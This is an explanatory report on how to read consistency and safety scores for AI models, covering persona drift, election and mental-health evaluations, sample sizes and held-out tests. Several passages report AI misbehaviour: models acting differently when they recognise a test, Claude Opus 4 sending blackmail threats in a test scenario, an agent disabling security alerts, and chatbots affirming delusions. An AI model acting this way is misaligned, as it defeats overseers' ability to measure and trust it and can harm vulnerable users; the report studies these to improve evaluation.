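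Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues consider this a serious instability. However, a model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. This variation rules out a claim of perfect consistency, but it hardly amounts to a change in personality. Answers to a few questions may also vary much more than the average.

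The 19 models below 50 billion parameters were less consistent when the conversation history was kept in view than when each question was asked in isolation, while the four larger models were more consistent. Longer conversations therefore don't always destabilise a model, but four large models are too few to conclude that size is the reason.

### Coding sessions with thousands of steps

Most persona tests last tens of turns, but people who program with AI agents may keep one session going for hours. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a long session changes the reserved manner that developers train into an assistant. It uses 57 real sessions from 29 donors, and each session has between 28 and 2,484 user turns. For example, a model that says in a new chat that it has no preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language after a long session.

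Asking such a question mid-session could affect the rest of the session, so Ding and colleagues copied the session at chosen points, asked the question in the copy and then discarded the copy. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. A grading model scored each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without being told which version it came from.

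In one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler. Across all 57 sessions, tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, the shift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. The 1% model at the start of this section would describe this pattern poorly. Drift also persisted through *compaction*, in which the software replaces old messages with a summary to save space. The average change over 169 compactions was only 0.03 points.

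Text from an unrelated coding session shifted the replies about as much as the real history did. This suggests that a model adopts a different manner when it reads a lot of real agent work, rather than gradually losing its character. When asked what it was, the model still gave answers close to the fully assistant-like end of the scale. The replies changed mostly in tone and in willingness to express preferences, which some users might welcome.

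The size of the effect depends heavily on the grader. The main grader's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, but scores from graders in five model families differed even on the direction of the gap. Ding and colleagues therefore rely more on measures that need no grader, such as whether a reply obeys a strict format, and on comparisons between models that gave the same result with every grader.

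In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by contrast, coding conversations generally stayed stable, while drift was most common in conversations about philosophy and therapy. That study tracked the internal activity of three open models, whereas *ContextEcho* graded written answers, so both results could be right. A persistence figure should state the subject of the conversations as well as their length, because a model that stays stable over fifty turns of debugging may still drift in a therapy conversation of the same length.

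### When the name stays the same and the model changes

A persistence figure can also go out of date, because providers update the models behind their product names and may no longer serve the one that was tested. Even within the forum post's two months, "GPT" and "Claude" could each have covered more than one version. In *ContextEcho*, Claude Opus 4.1 showed almost no shift in the main session, while Claude Opus 5, which the researchers added in September 2026, had a gap of 1.20 points, the largest in that round. The two tests used different sets of sessions, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the claim that "Claude Opus keeps its manner in long sessions" might have been fair for one version and wrong for the other.

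The surrounding software can change too. Fraile Navarro kept the model fixed by using a dated snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. But the developers of OpenClaw, the program behind Paul, later fixed the fault by making it send the persona description on every turn. The same model would therefore keep the persona under the new software but not under the old.

For a claim about persistence over months, the end of a model version is another form of censoring. If a provider replaces a model after ten weeks, the tester knows that the behaviour lasted ten weeks but cannot find out how much longer it would have continued. Results from the new version belong on a separate curve. To compare the two versions, the tester can run the same scenarios on both while both are available, using a test that can distinguish a lost ability from a new default answer, which the prime-number test cannot do.

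## Developers' own scores compared with outside tests and real use

Developers often publish very high consistency figures for their own models, while outside testers publish much lower ones for what looks like the same product. Sometimes the model has changed between the two tests, and the tests may also measure different things.

### A perfect score on election policy

In April 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections, Anthropic reported in *An update on our election safeguards* that Claude Opus 4.7 had responded appropriately to 100% of the prompts in a test of the company's election policy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The test contains 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. A model passes by declining a harmful request or complying with a legitimate one.

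Anthropic gives no confidence interval. If it ran each prompt once, the two models differed by one response, since 599 out of 600 is 99.8%. If the prompts are also independent, the exact 95% intervals start at 99.4% for Opus 4.7 and 99.1% for Sonnet 4.6. For the 300 harmful requests alone, the interval for Opus 4.7 starts at 98.8%, so it could comply with as many as one such request in 82.

Anthropic doesn't name the people who wrote the prompts or say who or what graded the answers. It describes the prompts as based on how people talk to Claude about elections, and traces the approach to its own *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024), which described a mix of in-depth expert testing and large automated evaluations. The 600 prompts are therefore a two-sided but self-designed test set.

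The same announcement includes a harder test, in which simulated users tried over several turns to draw the models into influence operations, such as campaigns with fake personas. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Anthropic doesn't give the number of conversations. Sonnet's score is almost ten points below its 99.8% on the 600 prompts, so the 99.8% alone overstates how well the model copes with a persistent user.

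### One in three answers wrong or outdated

The day before the midterms, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported a much worse result for Claude. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, had put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. Across all seven, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

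IFPG's figure of one in three and Anthropic's 99.8% are compatible because IFPG tested factual accuracy, while Anthropic tested whether Claude follows a usage policy. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. This answer fails IFPG's test but could pass Anthropic's, because under the policy, Claude should answer legitimate questions about voting.

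The tests probably also involved different models. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in April. IFPG collected its answers in October, after Anthropic had released newer models, and NPR identifies the chatbot only as Claude.

Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its research through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send prompts to a model. It said some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website in a separate internal test and found them comparable.

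Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because the instructions given to a model can change its behaviour a lot. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tested chatbots in simulated conversations with adolescents, a prompt alerting the chatbots to teenage users cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But if the results of IFPG's comparison hold up, the API does not explain Claude's high error rate. Publishing the number of questions compared and the two error rates would let readers judge this.

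### The same model in both kinds of test

An earlier outside test allows a cleaner comparison because the model is known. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research group. One was Sonnet 4.6, which had scored 99.8% on Anthropic's policy test two months earlier.

They asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. Before grading, they compiled full answers from official sources. A model then reviewed each response for possible errors and omissions, and human analysts made the final judgement. In English, 64% of Sonnet 4.6's answers were accurate and complete, and the share was 14 points lower in Spanish.

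The other 36% were not all false. Across the six models, 29% of English answers had a fault, but more than half of those were basically correct and lacked something a voter might need, such as a deadline. About 12% of answers were outdated or inaccurate.

The researchers also asked leading questions that contained false or misleading claims about elections. The six models together refuted 91% of these claims in English, and none endorsed more than 4%. Sonnet 4.6 resisted false claims and followed Anthropic's policy well, but over a third of its answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. A single score for its handling of elections would not have shown this difference.

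De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes to their rules or a history of controversy, ran each prompt once and used the API for five of the six models. They warn that the results reflect higher-risk conditions and are not a national estimate. They also describe their test as a best case in another respect, because longer conversations might make the models more likely to go along with a user's false claims.

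Anthropic wrote over 200 questions about the midterms, each in three variations, and checked whether they made Claude search the web. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. Anthropic concluded that users asking about the midterms "are consistently routed to up-to-date information", but the test only checked whether Claude started a search. When De la Fuente and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 with web search enabled, it still referred to 2024 dates nine times. Searching probably helps, since only a third of the answers without any citations were complete.

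Outside tests also give conflicting results. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) compares several such tests, including two by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models.

| Test | What counted against an answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG, all election questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, all election questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
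| IFPG, voting logistics | Wrong or outdated information | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English voter questions | Wrong or outdated information | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English voter questions | Wrong, outdated or incomplete information | 29% |
| Forum AI, May, election questions | Any factual error | About 36% |
| Forum AI, November, election questions | Any factual error | Nearly 40% |

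The two tests that counted wrong or outdated information about voting procedures got similar results, 13.9% and 12%, despite using different questions and partly different chatbots. Forum AI's figures are harder to explain. Its May test, described in *Introducing NewsBench*, counts a stock price that is off by a few dollars as an error, so a long answer full of precise figures has many chances to fail. The company's AI judges agreed with its experts 86% of the time, which leaves room for grading errors too. Infobae points out that the news agency AFP reported the November result without giving the number of questions or the scoring method.

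Outside testers can have interests of their own. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, has argued that AI developers grade their own homework and that outside evaluation is needed. She may well be right, but her company does outside evaluation. Its figures need the same information about prompts and grading as Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI updated the default ChatGPT model, GPT-5, on 3 October 2025 to improve its replies to people in distress, with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Automated graders judged whether the replies complied with OpenAI's guidelines.

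| Area | August version | October version | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% | About 80% |

The fourth column can be calculated from the two before it. For psychosis and mania, for example, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a relative fall of 89%.

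These samples are large enough that chance is a minor concern. With 1,000 independent conversations, the Wilson interval around 92% runs from 90.2% to 93.5%. The choice of conversations matters more, because OpenAI selected cases likely to produce bad replies and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that the company built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses.

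Selecting hard cases probably makes the October version's 92% lower than its score would be on typical conversations about mental health. But it can also exaggerate the improvement, because the cases are ones where the *old* models did badly. This bias is the reverse of the one in the pilot that keeps only the successes. Suppose an old model fails in 5% of conversations, and the correlation between runs of the same conversation is 0.4. If an author keeps only conversations where the old model failed once, it will fail again in 43% of them (0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95). A new model that also fails 5% of the time, but in unrelated conversations, will fail in 5% of them. The scores will be 57% and 95%, although neither model is better overall.

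Selection is unlikely to explain all of OpenAI's improvement, because its estimates from real use also fell a lot. They fell less than the test results in two of the three areas, as one would expect if selection had contributed. OpenAI also used the same guidelines to train the model and to assess it. This is a sensible way to teach a behaviour, but the score then measures how well the model learned those guidelines, which may differ from what another clinician would recommend.

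The announcement and the addendum define a pass differently. The announcement describes the percentages as compliance with "desired behavior". The addendum has almost identical scores for mental health (0.273 and 0.926) and emotional reliance (0.507 and 0.976), apparently the same results, but defines them as the share of replies without content that OpenAI's policies disallow. That is a lower standard, because a reply can avoid disallowed content and still be unhelpful to someone in a crisis.

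### How far the clinicians agreed

OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 replies. Compared with GPT-4o, an older model, they found that the new GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired replies for psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, 52% fewer for self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. These reductions are not directly comparable to those in the table, which use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline, but they are evidence of improvement that doesn't depend on an automated grader.

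The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of the replies. If each clinician approved 70% of replies, they would agree on 58% by chance alone, and agreement of 74% would give a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair", which is also the usual label for a kappa of that size.

The clinicians' comparison can still be useful despite this disagreement, since a strict and a lenient clinician can both prefer the same model. But the disagreement limits what a compliance score of 92% can mean, because the automated grader applies a single standard to replies that clinicians judge differently.

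### Over 95% in long conversations

For long conversations, OpenAI created another set of difficult cases based on real situations and estimated that its latest models had "maintained over 95% reliability". The announcement doesn't define reliability or give the number of conversations.

A later announcement shows how much the figure depends on the test. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% after further updates. OpenAI gives no starting rate, but it must have been two-thirds or lower, because a higher rate would exceed 100% after rising by half. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the starting rate was at most 50%.

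Either way, the starting score was far below 95%. The May test focused on conversations in which the risk becomes clear only gradually, and was probably much harder. Both figures could be correct, but someone who had read only the October announcement might have thought there was little left to improve.

### What outsiders found

Two outside tests in late 2025 produced less favourable results. In one, reported by Booth (2025) in *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*, campaigners gave the same 120 prompts, many about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses and GPT-4o 52. This may not contradict the clinicians' preference for GPT-5, because Booth describes the version OpenAI launched in August, while the clinicians assessed the October update.

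The difference in the campaigners' results is also uncertain. GPT-5's harmful response rate was 9 points higher, with a 95% interval from −3 to +22 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more precise, but it requires knowing on how many prompts the models differed.

The other test came after the October update. Ruth Lawes reported for the British radio station LBC that a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist played characters with mental health problems, including a suicidal teenager and a person with psychosis. They found that ChatGPT-5 "affirmed, enabled and failed to challenge" delusional beliefs. OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) dates the report to 30 November, and eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) specifies the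 free version of ChatGPT-5.

A handful of role-plays cannot show whether OpenAI's 92% is too high, since the model could fail in several conversations and still comply in 92% of a large set. The failures do prove that the update had not solved the problem, and they are valuable evidence because specialists held the conversations and read the transcripts.

A larger outside test, *Beyond Simulations* (2026), comes from the makers of Ash, a competing mental health chatbot. They reran published tests on several GPT-5 models and Ash. One test measures how often a model directly gives the information requested in 30 questions about suicide. *Beyond Simulations* reports average rates of 54% for GPT-5, 68% for GPT-5.1, 60% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Ash.

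A direct answer can be safe. Clinicians had rated the questions by risk, and on the six riskiest, GPT-5 never answered directly and GPT-5.2 almost never did. Ash gave no direct answers to 20 of the 30 questions, which might reflect caution or deny people harmless information. The headline comparison favours a product that gives fewer direct answers, and Ash's makers stood to benefit from the result.

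GPT-5.1 answered the six riskiest questions directly 13.67% of the time, but nearly all of those answers came from one question, which it answered directly in 81% of runs. The reported p-value for the difference between GPT-5.1 and Ash is below 0.001. The test seems to treat about 600 repeated runs per model as independent, even though the result depends almost entirely on one question. The result is good evidence of a specific fault that OpenAI could repair, but much weaker evidence about very risky questions in general.

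In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot had taken part. This method can reduce such disputes because it prevents loyalty to a product from affecting the ratings, although the conversations came from only ten simulated users.

### Estimates from real conversations

Tests of real use avoid artificial scenarios, but the relevant events may be extremely rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so it has to find those messages before it can measure how well the model responds to them.

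Suppose 100 of a million messages are relevant, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag 90 relevant messages and about 1,000 irrelevant ones, so only about 8% of the flagged messages are real cases. If the model responds well to nearly all the false alarms, its score on flagged messages can be higher than its score on the real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off between catching relevant messages and avoiding false alarms, and cautions that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly.

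Such estimates are also easy to compare wrongly. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* used hospital records to estimate the prevalence of "AI psychosis" at 0.013%, and described this as converging with OpenAI's figures. But the hospital estimate counts documented cases in which AI use made psychosis worse, and is conditional on a recorded diagnosis. OpenAI's 0.01% is the share of messages with possible signs of an emergency, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. Neither figure confirms the other, because they have different numerators and denominators.

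### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a score differ from behaviour in real use even when the scenarios and grading are good. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, with one pass rate for those runs and another for the rest. The expected score is then

a × pass rate when aware + (1 − a) × pass rate when unaware

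Suppose a model's pass rate in real use is the same as its pass rate in test runs where it doesn't recognise the test. The error in its score is then the share of runs in which it does recognise the test, multiplied by the difference in pass rate between those runs and the others. For example, a model might recognise the test in 25% of runs and keep its values in 90% of the others. If it always keeps them when it recognises the test, it will score 92.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points too high. If it keeps them in only 70% of those runs, it will score 85%, which is 5 points too low.

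A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it expects to be graded. It could also behave worse in a test because it thinks that the people in the story are fictional, or that the tester wants to see whether it can complete a difficult task. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 sent threats far less often when it concluded that the scenario was a test, but other models or scenarios may not show the same pattern.

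Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes measurements by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the model to tell evaluations from real deployment data, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. The test measured what the model can recognise when asked, so it does not show how often the model considers whether it is being evaluated without a prompt to do so.

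The institute also counted how often each model mentioned, without prompting, that it might be in a test. In a sabotage evaluation, Opus 4.8 did so in 26.3% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 21.7%. In the continuation evaluation, Opus 4.8 did so in 1.2% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 3.4%. The rates varied widely between tests, and the newer model's rate was not always higher. The counts omit cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down.

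Anthropic tried to measure how evaluation awareness affected Opus 4.8's behaviour by suppressing the associated internal activity. Deception and cooperation with misuse rose moderately, which suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. As a control, Anthropic also suppressed patterns that should have been irrelevant, and suppressing one of these reduced the model's comments about being tested roughly as much. Some of the changes might therefore come from disturbing the model's internal activity in general.

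NPR quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching them. OpenAI's own comparison of tests with production shows a more mixed picture.

### Warnings in tests and in production

*How we measure alignment* describes an OpenAI study of whether models respect warnings. Models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so their test scores were too pessimistic. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it detects a test.

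OpenAI's experiments suggest that part of the explanation is how a model interprets the test's purpose. If it interprets the test as one of skill, for example, it might treat a warning as an obstacle the tester wants it to overcome, whereas the same warning would look like a real instruction in production.

Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in production, so a test can rank models usefully even when its rates for several of them are wrong. This supports using such a score to choose between two versions of a model, but not to predict how many warnings the chosen version will ignore. OpenAI's post gives no rates for the comparison, so readers can't tell how far the test rates were from the production rates or how closely the rankings matched.

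Production data also have flaws. OpenAI notes that its monitors may miss bad behaviour, that safeguards may block an action before anyone learns what the model would have done, and that different models receive different tasks. Its internal data also reflect how its researchers work, which may differ from how customers use the product.

Having different models continue real conversations from the same point, with identifying details removed, can make the comparison fairer. In tests of agents, another model imitates the responses of the software tools, but an inconsistency in those responses can reveal to the tested model that the task is a simulation.

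### What a fixed test set is good for

A developer's fixed test set is most useful for detecting *regressions*, behaviour that gets worse from one version to the next. If the prompts, settings and grader stay the same, some of their faults will affect both versions alike, so the difference between the scores can be informative even when neither score is a good estimate of behaviour in real use.

Most scores in OpenAI's October addendum rose with the new version, but the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. Without the number of prompts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that fall is more than chance. On SimpleQA, a test with about 4,000 factual questions, the new version's hallucination rate (how often it gave false answers) rose from 49% to 52%. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives an interval of roughly 1 to 5 percentage points for the increase, so this small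 increase was probably real. An announcement that covered only sensitive conversations would not have included this result.

A test that the current model passes every time can still reveal a regression. If Opus 4.7's successor scored 97% on Anthropic's 600 election prompts, the 18 new failures would be a clear reason to investigate. But the test cannot show improvement beyond 100%, which is why OpenAI prefers tests that its models do not yet pass perfectly.

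A fixed set of tests also cannot detect failures that nobody thought to include. During internal use at OpenAI, an agent was told not to send Slack messages, took this to cover monitoring notifications, and so disabled security alerts. A test author could easily have failed to anticipate that misunderstanding. OpenAI therefore uses other AI agents to search for new kinds of failure, and turns the failures it confirms into tests for later models.

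Outside testers can find failures that a developer's staff would miss, but developers may give them very little time. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary.

Adding new cases makes a test set more useful but makes its overall score harder to compare over time. A model that scores 96% on 500 old cases and 60% on 100 new ones has a combined score of 90%, so it may look worse than a predecessor that scored 94% on the old cases alone. A developer can avoid this by reporting the old and new cases separately and running the previous model on both.

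## Sample size planning, held-out scenarios and replication

An author who hopes to publish a high consistency figure can work out how many scenarios the claim needs before writing any of them.

### How many scenarios a claim needs

To estimate a rate, the author chooses a margin of error d, guesses the true rate p, and solves the textbook interval formula for n:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a rate near 95% and a margin of ±3 points, the required sample size is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0009, which rounds up to 203 scenarios. The author in the invented example had 20. A margin of ±1 point would require 1,825, because dividing the margin by three multiplies the sample size by nine.

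The required sample size also depends on the guessed pass rate. If the true rate turns out to be 90%, a margin of ±3 points requires 385 scenarios, and 203 give only ±4.1. These figures use the Wald formula, but it is accurate enough for planning at this size. An assistant that passes 193 of 203 scenarios has a Wilson interval from 91.2% to 97.3%, which is close to the planned precision.

For a claim that failures are rare, the author can turn round the calculation behind the rule of three. If f is the failure rate to rule out, the number of scenarios the assistant must get through without a failure is

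n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

It takes 299 scenarios without a failure to put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%.

This test is hard to pass, even for an assistant whose true failure rate is below the limit. An assistant that fails 0.5% of the time, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 scenarios without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Using 473 scenarios and allowing one failure supports the same claim, and raises the chance of passing at that 0.1% rate to 92%.

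The author has to choose between these designs before testing starts. Someone who starts with 299 scenarios, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 has given the assistant two chances to pass. An assistant that fails 1% of the time would then pass in nearly 8% of attempts instead of 5%.

Comparing two models usually takes more scenarios than estimating one rate. If both models face the same scenarios once each, Miller gives the number needed as

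n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference in scores) / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting it. In Miller's example, a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. That example assumes pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Two assistants that both pass about 95% of scenarios, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, would need about 415.

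### More scenarios or more runs

All these numbers are counts of independent scenarios. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much scores vary when test items share an origin. One of the tests, GSM-Symbolic, generates many versions of a school maths problem from each template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from it and compared one model's scores across the sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

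Shared origins sometimes matter less. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, drawing 40 tasks from two code repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

A small pilot can show an author which situation applies. Using a pilot on 15 other maths questions, Qiu predicted that the ten-template design would have 3.49 times the standard deviation of the spread-out design, and the measured ratio was 3.52. Those are medians over 20 repetitions, and single pilots were off by up to 16%. The pilot can also be used to correct confidence intervals. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template design contained the true score only 54% of the time. After Qiu widened the intervals using the pilot's estimate of ρ, here the correlation between problems from one template, those for the designs with shared templates contained the true score between 93%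 and 98% of the time.

Authors also have to decide how often to run each scenario. If new scenarios cost nothing extra, the answer is once: *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of responses, one response per prompt gives the smallest variance. But good scenarios do cost something. If writing one costs c_s and producing and grading a run costs c_r, the best number of runs per scenario is

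m = √( (c_s / c_r) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Suppose an author has $1,000, a scenario costs $20 to write and a run costs $1.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios the budget allows | Effective sample size if ρ is 0.4 | Effective sample size if ρ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 2 | 45 | 64 | 50 |
| 5 | 40 | 77 | 48 |
| 10 | 33 | 72 | 40 |
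| 50 | 14 | 34 | 17 |

A few runs per scenario are worth paying for when runs are cheap and ρ is moderate. Fifty are a waste in either case.

An author needs repeated runs to estimate ρ. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot that runs 100 randomly chosen items ten times each, then compares variation within items to variation between them. Once the within-item variance divided by the number of runs is much smaller than the between-item variance, further runs add little.

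Testing more prompt wordings uses budget that could go to more questions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions within a subject accounted for about 72% of the variance on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The paper's planning method therefore adds new questions first and new wordings once the questions run out. A plan that used only one wording stopped improving when there were no new questions left to add.

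Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, repeat selected tasks and use the disagreements between runs to bound the error. On a coding benchmark, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, their intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

### A held-out test, step by step

A large test can still be biased if its author chose the scenarios while developing the prompt. The remedy is to test the claim on *held-out scenarios*, which nobody used or saw during development. The invented author could proceed as follows:

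1. Define the population in writing, for example "requests from adult users in which an honest answer would disappoint them", with the languages, topics and conversation lengths it includes.
2. Draw scenarios at random from real requests that fit the definition. If there are none, give the definition to another person and ask for scenarios, without showing that person the old ones or their results.
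3. Freeze the model version, the system prompt, the settings and the grading rule.
4. Preregister the analysis, which means depositing a dated plan where the author cannot change it. The plan states the number of scenarios and runs, what counts as a pass, how to treat refusals and technical errors, when to exclude a scenario, and which interval to report.
5. Run the test once.
6. Publish the development and held-out figures side by side.

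Preregistration mainly protects against decisions that seem reasonable once the result is known. If the author finds an ambiguous scenario among the failures, the plan determines whether it stays in. If the plan didn't cover the problem, the author can report the score with and without that scenario. The author can still explore the data further, as long as readers can tell which analyses came later.

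Variants of one idea should all be in the pilot set or all in the held-out set. Qiu first split the maths templates separately within each difficulty level, then found that most of the original questions behind the pilot templates also had an easier or harder version in the held-out set. Correcting this barely changed the main prediction. Such overlap could matter much more when an author has repeatedly adjusted a prompt until it handles one of the variants.

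Suppose the invented author follows these steps with 40 scenarios by another writer, and the assistant keeps its stated values in 31.

| | Development scenarios | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The author | Someone who had not seen the development scenarios |
| Passes | 19 of 20 | 31 of 40 |
| Score | 95% | 77.5% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 76.4% to 99.1% | 62.5% to 87.7% |

The headline should be "kept its values in 31 of 40 held-out scenarios (78%; 95% interval 62% to 88%)". The earlier result of 19 out of 20 (95%) should appear further down, with a note that the author wrote and worked with those scenarios. Pooling the two sets to get 50 of 60 (83%) would let the selection of scenarios affect the headline figure again.

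The author's scenarios may have been too easy, but the gap between the two scores could also be due to chance. If both sets had the same true pass rate, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in seven. The held-out result does, however, fairly conclusively rule out a true rate of 95% on the new writer's scenarios, since an assistant with that rate would pass 31 or fewer of 40 less than once in 5,000 tests. For a margin of ±3 percentage points around the lower rate, the next test will need about 745 scenarios.

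*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented dilemmas similar to the company's tests for blackmail and sabotage. The average rate of misconduct on three such tests fell from 22% to about 3%, and to about 1% with more training data. However, this training did not reduce misconduct on held-out automated audits.

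A very different set of training examples, in which a *user* faces a dilemma and asks for advice, produced the same improvement on the three tests with about 1/28 as much data. It also had the best overall result on an automated assessment of the versions compared. The scores on the three tests alone could not have shown which training had worked more broadly.

### How reuse wears out a held-out set

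Suppose the author reads the nine failures, adds a sentence to the system prompt for each one, and reruns the test, and the assistant passes all 40 scenarios. This score is now a development figure because the prompt was revised using the same scenarios. The pass rate on new scenarios could still be 78%.

A held-out set stays useful for longer if the author sees only the total score, but repeatedly keeping the prompt that scored higher still inflates the result. The same thing happens across a field when many developers use one public benchmark to choose between models. Publishing a benchmark also lets its items get into training data. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers address the limits of reused datasets and prepare for contamination.

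A held-out set can become less useful even if it stays secret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models may easily recognise a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation.

An author who can produce 120 held-out scenarios could seal them in three batches of 40, open one batch for each major version, and move it to the development set afterwards. Each estimate would be less precise than one using all 120 scenarios. At a pass rate near 78%, the margin of error is about ±13 points for 40 scenarios and ±7 for 120.

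An outside body can keep the scenarios instead. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme in which it tests models on datasets that researchers contribute and model developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Repeating a result and testing a claim

A second team could send the same 40 scenarios to the same model version, with the same settings and grader. If it also counts about 31 passes, the first count was probably not due to a mistake or chance. But the rerun would also repeat any fault in the scenarios. For example, rerunning the 500 prime numbers from the 2023 study of ChatGPT would probably have shown the same collapse in accuracy, and a team would have needed to test different numbers to find the flaw.

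According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, a NIST publication on statistical models for AI evaluation distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the broader population of similar questions. Rerunning the 40 scenarios gives a better estimate of benchmark accuracy. A claim like "the assistant keeps its values" is about generalized accuracy, so a replication has to use new scenarios from the same population.

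Such a replication can differ a lot from the original by chance. With 40 new scenarios, a second team's result could be up to about 18 points above or below the first without being much evidence that the true rates differ. A single replication that scores 65% is therefore weak evidence that the original result was wrong.

Other replications change the model or the grader. The rerun of the blackmail scenarios, for example, used four newer models. Changing the grader takes the least work, because a new grader can score the saved transcripts without another run of the model.

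If a second team changes the scenarios, model and grader at once and gets a lower score, it can't tell which change caused the drop. It helps to start with an exact rerun and then change one thing at a time. A claim that holds after all the changes is much stronger than one that holds only in the rerun. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is difficult to make sure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

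### What a replication has to hold fixed

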